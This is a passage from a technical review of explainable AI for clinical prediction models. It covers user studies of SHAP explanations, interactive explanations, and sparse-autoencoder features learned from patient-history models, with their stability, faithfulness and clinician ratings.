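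Conversation may appeal to people partly because the answers are sentences. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method that removes one value at a time and records how the prediction changes. Members of the public and medical students said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. Once the researchers took format into account, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart. The participants seem to have preferred text, whichever method produced the numbers.

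### What studies with clinicians measure

Most user studies in healthcare would not detect over-reliance. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covered 82 studies found in a May 2024 search. Thirty-five used tables and 27 used images. The participants were mostly suitable, since 75 of the studies included people with formal medical training, but the samples were often too small for the method. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those acknowledged this as a limitation.

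Researchers also tended to ask people how they felt about an explanation instead of testing what they could do with it:

- Thirty-three studies measured understanding, but 17 of them did so only by asking participants whether they understood.
- About 30 measured trust, and two measured or discussed reliance.
- One measured whether the explanation gave the causes that the model had actually used, which is the question of faithfulness.

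The figure for reliance is somewhat misleading because Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define reliance as willingness to let the machine decide. They put studies of whether an explanation changes people's decisions in a separate category, and found ten that measured this or something close to it.

Image and table studies differ most in whether they measured performance, meaning how often users reach the right answer with the system's help. Twelve of the 27 image studies (44%) measured it, compared with five of the 35 table studies (14%). One likely reason is that researchers can check a radiologist's reading of a scan against a known diagnosis, whereas many models of health records predict something that hasn't happened yet and that the doctor's own decision may affect.

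A controlled study from after the review's search did examine decisions based on record data. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, Hur, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of a model that recommends blood products before surgery. According to Barbu and colleagues' summary, the 63 participating surgeons and physicians accepted the recommendations more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP or the result alone. This is good evidence that clinicians find a SHAP chart insufficient. But greater acceptance helps patients only if the recommendations are right, and a well-written explanation could also make a wrong one more persuasive.

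Other studies with clinicians mostly collected opinions:

- *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* asked ten clinicians about three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts whether a COVID-19 patient needs a hospital bed. Only two of them thought aloud while using it.
- *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* compared three displays for predictions that a patient will need a breathing tube. Clinicians found a heat map of SHAP scores over time the most useful.
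- *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* had five clinicians rate SHAP explanations on seven questions, and itself warns against treating the favourable ratings as evidence of clinical benefit.

Such studies can help a designer choose a display, but they can't show whether it improves decisions.

Explanations can apparently mislead people even when they can see the evidence themselves. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and lay people judged images with AI advice. In some situations, adding an explanation may have hurt more than it helped.

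### Which benefits of interaction depend on seeing an image

Conversation is one way to make an explanation interactive, and researchers have also tried others with images. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, gave 24 people mock-up explanations of a model that identifies birds. Some showed heat maps of important pixels, some scored concepts such as "wing", and some pointed to similar parts of other birds. Each kind came in a static version and three interactive ones:

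- Filtering used a slider to hide the less important parts of the explanation.
- Overlays connected a part of the picture with its name when the user hovered over it.
- Counterfactuals let the user edit the bird, such as by changing the colour of its wing, and see how the prediction and explanation changed.

Filtering should work for tables with almost no changes. Twelve participants said that it made the explanations less overwhelming, and a clinician with a long list of SHAP scores would presumably also want to see only the largest. Filtering has a bigger drawback for her, though, because showing only the top five columns hides the rest of the patient's data, whereas a birdwatcher who hides most of the explanation can still see the bird.

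Participants preferred overlays to the static version, mainly because overlays showed them what they were looking at. Columns in a table already have names, but a name like "thal" can be as obscure as an unlabelled patch of pixels. Participants in Barbu and colleagues' study similarly asked for plain-language labels that appear on demand, with units and normal ranges.

Counterfactuals depend most on users being able to see what changed. Fifteen participants found that the visible changes helped them identify parts of the bird, and six used the edits to correct a misunderstanding of the concept scores. But 12 found this version overwhelming. It had six menus with two options each, giving 64 possible birds. With two options per column, the 13 columns in the heart disease data would give 8,192 possible patients, and columns such as age and cholesterol can take many more than two values.

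Panigrahi and colleagues recommend allowing only one edit at a time so that the user can see what caused each change. Most participants already worked this way, resetting one edit before trying the next in 61 of 72 trials. However, even a single edit to a patient's record can make it impossible, for example by raising the weight while height and BMI stay the same. Moving a slider can cause the same problem.

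None of the interactive versions significantly improved people's ratings of how well they understood the model. Participants had only about two minutes with each explanation, so longer use might help. It might also do harm, since Panigrahi and colleagues warn that people may keep editing an explanation until it agrees with what they already believe.

### Questions that no column can answer

The conversational systems above used tables with 8 to 13 columns, while the psychiatric records have 989. If a psychiatrist asked why the invented patients A and B both scored high, she would get the same two SHAP lists as before, written as sentences, and would still have to work out that both lists concern anxiety.

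She also could not ask directly how anxiety affects the predictions, because TalkToModel's grammar accepts only the names of existing columns, and these records have no column for anxiety as a whole. The system can join filters with "or", so she could ask about patients who have lorazepam, alprazolam or either of the two anxiety codes. But she would have to build the concept herself, code by code, which Lage and Doshi-Velez's program was meant to make easier.

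Learned features are harder to explain in conversation. The assistant might correctly reply that feature 412 contributed most, but a doctor can't use that answer until somebody finds out what feature 412 stands for. The language model in the Explainability Assistant couldn't suggest a meaning because it is never given any results. A model that was given them could propose a plausible name within seconds, and He and colleagues' results suggest that many users would believe it.

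## Sparse features in models of patient histories

In 2026, two teams trained sparse autoencoders on models of patient histories and tried to find out what the features stood for. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath let the autoencoder learn its features freely, then list the codes that activate each one. Yeo and colleagues design the autoencoder so that every feature comes with a short list of variables and the hours in which it is active.

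### Explaining a feature by the codes that activate it

Sainsbury and colleagues studied their own small model, FlatASCEND, which has 14.5 million parameters. It processes a patient's history much as a language model processes text. Each event is one code, such as a diagnosis of sepsis, a prescription for metformin, or a troponin result in the highest fifth of all such results. The model uses the codes so far to predict the next one and the time until it occurs. The vocabulary has only about 240 codes, so exact laboratory values are lost.

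The team trained a separate sparse autoencoder at each of ten points in the model, from the input (layer 0) to the output (layer 9). Each autoencoder turns 384 internal values into 3,072 features and keeps the 16 strongest for each event. Because an event is a single code, the team could tally the codes that each feature responds to. A clinician then reads a list of codes instead of a set of patient histories.

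Feature 2187 is an example from layer 6 of the model for MIMIC-IV hospital records. High levels of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, account for 30% of its activations. The feature also responds to a high white cell count (leukocytosis) and to electrolyte replacement. Sainsbury and colleagues describe it as elevated troponin with leukocytosis. It predicted death more strongly than any other single feature.

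A doctor would find this combination believable, since a heart attack can raise both values. But the counts only partly support the name. It leaves out the electrolytes, and high troponin accounts for less than a third of the activations. The word "with" also suggests that the feature activates only when the same patient has both findings. The counts would look the same if it responded to high troponin in some patients and to a high white cell count in others. FlatASCEND's representation of each code depends on earlier codes, so the feature may well depend on the combination. Comparing its strength at high troponin results in patients with and without an earlier high white cell count could test this.

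Other features from layer 6 vary in how much they combine:

- Feature 696 responds to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which together keep patients on a ventilator sedated. Lorazepam is a benzodiazepine too, and in the psychiatric records it was a sign of anxiety.
- Feature 60 is mostly warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, which accounts for 84% of its activations.
- Feature 31, from the model for outpatients, responds almost entirely to normal sodium results.

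Sainsbury and colleagues picked their examples from features that activated mostly on one category of code, so a typical feature is probably harder to name.

### From single codes to groups of thirty

The features change a great deal between the input and layer 6. These figures come from INSPECT, a dataset of 19,000 outpatients:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features that respond to a single code | 45.7% | 0.5% |
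| Average number of codes per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features that respond to a single category of code | 85.3% | 4.4% |

Sainsbury and colleagues interpret this as a progression from codes to clinical concepts. The figures show only that later features respond to more codes on average, and a feature that responded to 30 unrelated codes would raise that average as much as one that responded to 30 related codes. The codes are still grouped to some extent, because 92.2% of the features at layer 6 get more than half of their activations from one category. But the categories are as broad as "laboratory result" or "drug", so sodium and troponin fall into the same one. The paper reports no assessment of the features by clinicians.

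A clinician can easily name the features at layer 0, but most of them repeat what is already in the record. The layer 6 features may reveal something about how the model combines events, but to interpret one, someone has to work out what roughly 30 codes have in common.

### Training again gives different features

A number called the seed determines the random values from which an autoencoder starts training. Sainsbury and colleagues trained theirs with three seeds on the same outpatient data and matched each feature with its closest counterpart in the other runs. They counted a match if the cosine similarity of the two features' directions was above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Only 21% of the features matched at layer 6, compared with 42.3% at layer 0, where many features are tied to one code, and 19.8% at layer 9. The paper cites a figure of 30% for language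 models.

If the same rate applies to the hospital records, feature 2187 has a nearly 80% chance of disappearing after retraining. A feature tied this closely to one laboratory result might be more likely than average to reappear, but nobody has checked. Sainsbury and colleagues recommend treating individual features as illustrations, not robust biomarkers.

The same instability appears in models of electrocardiograms. In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan (2026) trained 450 sparse autoencoders on six such models, using five depths, five dictionary sizes and three seeds. Every model got the same dictionary sizes, so dictionary size could not explain differences between models. On a collection of 100,000 electrocardiograms, the average similarity between features matched across seeds ranged from 0.29 to 0.38, depending on the model. But the overlap between seeds was 0.70 to 0.78 for the whole space that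 the most active features cover.

Two runs of an autoencoder can capture the same information but divide it into different features. Suppose one run finds two features that point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds two that point along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No feature in the first run has a similarity above 0.71 with any feature in the second. Yet each pair covers the whole plane, so either can describe any state of the model that the other can. The division into features is therefore partly arbitrary, even though the information is stable.

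The names depend on that division. If a hospital's clinicians spent weeks naming 3,072 features, the names would apply only to that dictionary, and the hospital would have to keep it unchanged. The instability also makes it harder to call any one feature the model's own concept, because a second dictionary may describe the same model about as well without that feature. Concept bottleneck models have the same problem when different sets of concepts predict equally well.

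Duan also tested whether single features follow 49 measurements that clinicians take from electrocardiograms. For each measurement, the program chose the best feature on training data and then tested it on new recordings. The average correlation was only 0.26 to 0.32, so even the best feature typically shared only about a tenth of its variation with the measurement. HuBERT-ECG's internal values were the easiest to rebuild from sparse features, but ECG-JEPA's features followed the measurements most closely. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee features that a cardiologist would recognise.

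### What the sparse features lose in prediction

Sainsbury and colleagues tested how much information about mortality the sparse features retain. They averaged each feature over all of a patient's events and fitted a logistic regression to predict death. They did the same with the full representation of 384 original internal values and with counts of the codes. The table gives the AUC for each. The eICU records come from intensive-care units in 208 hospitals.

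| Data used for the prediction | Sparse features | Full representation | Code counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| MIMIC-IV, full record | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| eICU, full record | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| INSPECT, first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

The high scores for full records are of no use to a doctor. Suppose a patient dies on the twelfth day in hospital. On the eleventh, the doctors stop treatment and switch to comfort care, and the last blood tests show failing organs. A model that has the full record predicts a death that the staff already expected. Forty-eight hours into the stay, when a prediction might still change the treatment, none of those entries exist yet.

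The scores may also be inflated because FlatASCEND's vocabulary includes a code for death. Sainsbury and colleagues removed this code from the code counts, but they computed the sparse features and the full representation from the full sequence of codes and don't mention removing it there. If the code stayed in, one sparse feature that detects it would be enough for an almost perfect score. Either way, the apparent advantage of sparse features on full records is not a reason to use them.

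On the first 48 hours of MIMIC-IV data, the sparse features did worse than counting codes. A doctor who wants a prediction from quantities she can understand would be better off with the counts, each of which already has a name. On eICU, the sparse features clearly beat the counts and scored only 0.009 lower than the full representation, well within the margin of error. On the outpatient data, the sparse features again did worse than the counts, but that result is based on only 41 deaths.

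A hospital could keep the original model's prediction and use the sparse features only to explain it, instead of predicting from them. But the explanation may then omit part of what the prediction depends on, and the reader can't tell which part.

Sparse features did even worse at predicting how long patients stay. On the full outpatient records, they explained 13% of the variation, compared with 67% for the full representation. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that keeping only the strongest features preserves clear events, such as a high troponin, but discards the many small values that encode amounts. If so, keeping 128 features per event instead of 16 should have helped, but the predictions became worse than predicting the average stay for everyone. They take this as evidence that sparse features specialise in events, but the regression has 3,072 inputs and may have overfitted.

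Like a linear probe, these predictions show only that the information is present, not that FlatASCEND uses the features. Sainsbury and colleagues therefore tried switching features off. Warfarin raises the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, and the patient histories that FlatASCEND generates partly reproduce this effect. If certain features represent a high INR, switching them off should weaken the effect.

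The usual way to switch off a feature is to replace the model's internal values *h* with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which adds the reconstruction error everywhere. Sainsbury and colleagues added only the difference that the change makes:

*h*′ = *h* + decoder(*z*′) − decoder(*z*),

where *z* holds the features and *z*′ is the same list with the chosen features set to zero. If nothing is set to zero, the last two terms cancel and the model runs as before. This reduced the background noise about 86-fold.

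Even so, the results were inconclusive. Switching off the INR features weakened the warfarin effect in three of the four experiments and strengthened it in the fourth. All four changes were within the range that the team got by switching off random features.

### Building variables and hours into a feature

A feature learned without restrictions may draw on hundreds of variables over many hours, so Yeo and colleagues built the Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder (TI-SAE), which restricts what a feature can be. They used the first 48 hours of 28,626 intensive-care episodes from MIMIC-III, with 135 variables, and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV, with 132. The five base models were a transformer with and without an extra round of pretraining, and three published designs, STraTS, HyMaTE and BAT. They predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than seven days.

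TI-SAE leaves the base model unchanged and arranges its internal values in a grid, with a row for each hour and a column for each variable. The activation of feature *k* at hour *t* is

*a*ₖ(*t*) = ReLU(Σ *w*ₖᵥ (*h*ₜᵥ · *d*ₖ) + *b*ₖ),

where the sum runs over the variables *v* measured in that hour. *h*ₜᵥ holds the base model's internal values for variable *v* at hour *t*, *d*ₖ is a direction that the feature looks for in them, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The variable weights *w*ₖᵥ can't be negative, and at most five of them differ from zero. When the autoencoder rebuilds the grid, it uses only the three largest. For a feature that Yeo and colleagues call acute kidney injury with oliguria (low urine output), these belong to creatinine, blood urea nitrogen and urine output.

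Each feature also has up to four time windows, which the paper calls islands. A window has a centre *μ* and a width *σ*, and its strength at hour *t* is

*g*(*t*) = exp(−(*t* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²).

Suppose the kidney feature has one window with *μ* = 24 and *σ* = 3. The window's strength is 1 at hour 24, 0.61 at hour 27, 0.14 at hour 30 and 0.01 at hour 33. The program multiplies the activation by the window's strength, so an activation of 2 becomes about 1.2 at hour 27 and 0.02 at hour 33. If a feature has several windows, the program adds their strengths and caps the total at 1.

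The list of variables is the same for every patient, but the program computes the centres and widths from each patient's activations. So the same kidney feature can describe an injury on the first day in one patient and on the second day in another.

This makes exemplars much easier to read. Karolczak and Stefanowski wanted to show people parts of rows instead of whole rows, but somebody had to find the right parts first. Here the feature determines which three variables to plot and which hours to mark. A clinician can feasibly compare three curves, instead of 135, for each of ten patients.

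Some lists are less neat than the one for kidney injury. A feature for severe metabolic acidosis, in which the blood is too acidic, combines two measures of acidity with a type of insulin. Yeo and colleagues suspect the insulin is there because some of the patients had diabetes. A feature for normal temperature also lists an antibiotic and a type of white blood cell, but both were recorded so rarely that the feature in effect measures only temperature.

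### Two stages of training

In the first stage (stage A), TI-SAE learns a dictionary of 1,280 features by rebuilding the grid, without using outcomes or concept labels. Each feature has four possible windows, which makes 5,120 in total, and the program keeps 128 of them for each patient. Training penalises features that duplicate another feature's variables or mix variables from different organ systems. Yeo and colleagues had sorted the variables into ten groups beforehand, such as renal, respiratory and neurological, with some variables in two groups.

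A feature can be necessary for rebuilding the grid without having any effect on the prediction. In stage B, a separate selector therefore learns which windows matter for each patient's predicted risk, while the dictionary and the base model stay fixed. If *z* is the base model's output before its conversion to a probability and *z*ₖₑₑₚ is the output from the selected windows alone, the selector minimises

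(*z*ₖₑₑₚ − *z*)²

plus a penalty that applies when leaving out the selected windows changes the output too little. It can spread a total weight of 64 over the windows. The selector is essential to the results. When Yeo and colleagues ranked windows of the ordinary transformer by activation alone, the faithfulness score described below was 0.037, compared with 0.086 with the selector.

### Testing faithfulness by replacing measurements

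To measure faithfulness, Yeo and colleagues ranked the measurements in a patient's record by importance, replaced each of the top ones with the patient's other value of the same variable recorded closest in time, and measured how much the prediction changed. The score is the average change as the share of replaced measurements rises to 50%, so higher is better. The strongest competing method in this test was TSR, which computes importance from the gradients of the prediction.

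| Base model | TI-SAE | TSR |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.086 | 0.063 |
| Transformer with pretraining | 0.076 | 0.054 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.062 |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.037 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.071 |

TI-SAE ranked first on four of the five base models. It failed on STraTS, which mixes the variables together by repeatedly averaging its internal values. Replacing the averaging with a more common step raised TI-SAE's score on one task from 0.015 to 0.044, though TSR still scored slightly higher.

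The ranking depends on how the researchers change the measurements. TI-SAE came first on only two base models when they deleted the measurements, and on only one, by 0.001, when they substituted the typical value for all patients. They prefer to substitute the nearest value because it keeps the altered record realistic. But if a patient's creatinine has been high all day, replacing one reading with the next changes very little, so this test can miss the lasting abnormalities that worry doctors. TI-SAE is competitive with the older methods but not clearly more faithful.

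Yeo and colleagues also switched off whole features. Switching off the 26 that the selector ranked highest changed the predicted probability of death by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 for 26 chosen at random from the selected features. This is better evidence than Sainsbury and colleagues obtained for their INR features. However, the base model made these predictions from TI-SAE's reconstruction, which only approximates the base model's normal internal values.

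### Whether the tidy features belong to the model

The kidney feature looks like a concept that the base model has learned. But the training penalised features that mix organ systems, so a tidy kidney feature might appear even if the model never treated those three variables as a unit. Yeo and colleagues provide the evidence for examining this by removing one restriction at a time. The scores are for the transformer's predictions of death in MIMIC-III:

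| Version | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Full TI-SAE | 0.149 |
| Without time windows | 0.145 |
| Without the penalty for mixing organ systems | 0.184 |
| Without the limit on variables | 0.061 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder with an adapted selector | 0.155 |

Without the limit on variables, each feature draws on 22 to 37 variables, and the explanation no longer identifies the measurements that matter. The ordinary sparse autoencoder scored as well as TI-SAE, but only after the researchers gave its selector information about the variables. Its features were also unreadable. The ten strongest for one patient were active in every patient, and a language model gave them labels as contradictory as "stable vital signs" and "hypotension requiring vasopressors".

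The penalty for mixing organ systems makes the features easier to read but the explanation less faithful. With the penalty, 91.9% of the features have at least two variables from the same organ system, compared with only 36.9% without it. Without the penalty, the autoencoder tends to learn combinations such as blood urea nitrogen, a score for eye opening and insulin. Some mixed features might make clinical sense, such as one that combines platelets, fibrinogen and bilirubin, all of which can change when the liver fails. The penalty discourages such features, although severe illness often affects several organs at once.

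The time windows are also partly imposed. Without them, features stay active almost evenly through all 48 hours. The windows let Yeo and colleagues describe one patient's early kidney decline at hour 20, a later injury at hour 33 and a coma at hour 46. A clinician would find that timeline useful, and each window follows the activations in that patient's record. But the windows hardly change the faithfulness score, so the test gives little evidence that the prediction depends on the timeline.

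The choice of layer raises the same problem. For the pretrained transformer, Yeo and colleagues rejected a layer with a faithfulness score of 0.216 and used one that scored 0.091. They did so because, on several tasks, the measurements the first layer marked as important matched a standard score of organ failure hardly better than chance. This choice is sensible for producing readable explanations. But an implausible explanation may be the correct account of what the model does, and a hospital would want to know about it.

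Checking whether the same features return after retraining doesn't settle the matter. In 77% of matched pairs from different seeds, the two features shared at least two of their three main variables. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 21% for FlatASCEND, because sharing two variables out of three is a looser requirement than pointing in nearly the same direction among 384 internal values. The organ penalty also makes agreement easier. By the paper's grouping, only about 1,400 pairs of variables belong to the same organ system, and 1,280 features with three variables each can contain up to 3,840 pairs. If each feature drew its variables at random from a single organ system, two dictionaries would probably share many pairs too. The paper's chance level of 1.2% doesn't rule this out, because it comes from pairing features at random instead of looking for the best match.

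How strongly a feature responds to different patients is a better test. By this measure, the correlation between matched features was 0.41. It fell to between 0.11 and 0.25 when the transformer was compared with the other four base models, even though 78% to 88% of the matched features still shared two variables. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the groupings of variables come largely from the data, while each model shapes when the features are active and how much they matter. A clinician who sees "creatinine, blood urea nitrogen, urine output" therefore learns more about intensive-care patients than about the model itself.

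### What four clinicians judged

Four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, rated 30 of the feature names written by a language model. For each feature, they saw the same information the model had used: the feature's three main variables, the odds of death when it was active, and up to ten example patients with their raw measurements. They rated each name from 1 ("completely wrong") to 5 ("accurate and clinically meaningful"). The clinicians' averages ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, and no name received a 1.

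The clinicians agreed less about individual names. For pairs of clinicians, kappa (agreement beyond chance) ranged from 0.11 to 0.47. These values partly reflect how little the ratings varied, since most were 4 or 5 and the typical difference was under one point. Six names got a 2 from at least one clinician. Some of these were too specific, such as "cardiogenic shock" for a feature whose variables can't distinguish that type of shock from others. Yeo and colleagues report that 16 names got at least 4 from "all three raters", but there were four raters, so the count may leave one out.

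The ratings are good evidence that the names fit the variables and patients shown to the clinicians, but they can't show that the base model uses the features. If a program grouped three kidney measurements and chose ten patients in whom they were abnormal, a clinician would rightly approve the name "acute kidney injury", whatever the model did with those measurements. A useful control would be to train TI-SAE on a base model with random weights, name its features the same way and mix those names with the real ones. If clinicians rated both sets about 4, the ratings would reflect the data and the built-in structure rather than anything the model had learned.

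The same clinicians also compared written explanations of the predicted risk of death for 50 patients. A language model wrote two for each patient. One used TI-SAE's five most important features and their names, and the other used the 75 most important measurements according to integrated gradients, an attribution method. Both versions also came with the patient's full table of values. The clinicians, and a second language model acting as judge, decided which explanation was better on three points. The table shows how many patients went to TI-SAE, to integrated gradients and to a tie:

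| | Majority of clinicians | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons in terms of clinical concepts | 39 / 4 / 7 | 33 / 15 / 2 |
| Helps decide what to do next | 23 / 9 / 18 | 32 / 18 / 0 |
| Faithful to the method's own output | 4 / 4 / 42 | 15 / 11 / 24 |

The clinicians and the judge preferred TI-SAE on the first two points, but the judge's verdicts on individual patients matched the clinicians' only about as often as expected by chance. The average kappa between a clinician and the judge was between −0.03 and 0.08. The clinicians agreed with one another hardly any better, with a kappa of 0.04 on concepts and 0.18 on usefulness. Yeo and colleagues attribute much of this to ties, since one clinician called 45 of the 50 pairs equally faithful and another never chose a tie. When two clinicians both picked a side on concepts, they agreed 68% of the time, but they would have agreed about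 64% of the time if each had chosen independently with the same overall preference as in the study. The judge can therefore substitute for the clinicians in finding which method people prefer on average, but not in deciding whether a particular explanation is good.

The first question also favours TI-SAE, because it asks for concepts and only TI-SAE's explanations started from named ones. When Yeo and colleagues removed the names and descriptions but kept the variables, weights and time windows, the judge preferred TI-SAE for 24 patients and integrated gradients for 23. When they instead had a language model group each patient's measurements from integrated gradients into concepts, those explanations beat TI-SAE's 39 to 11.
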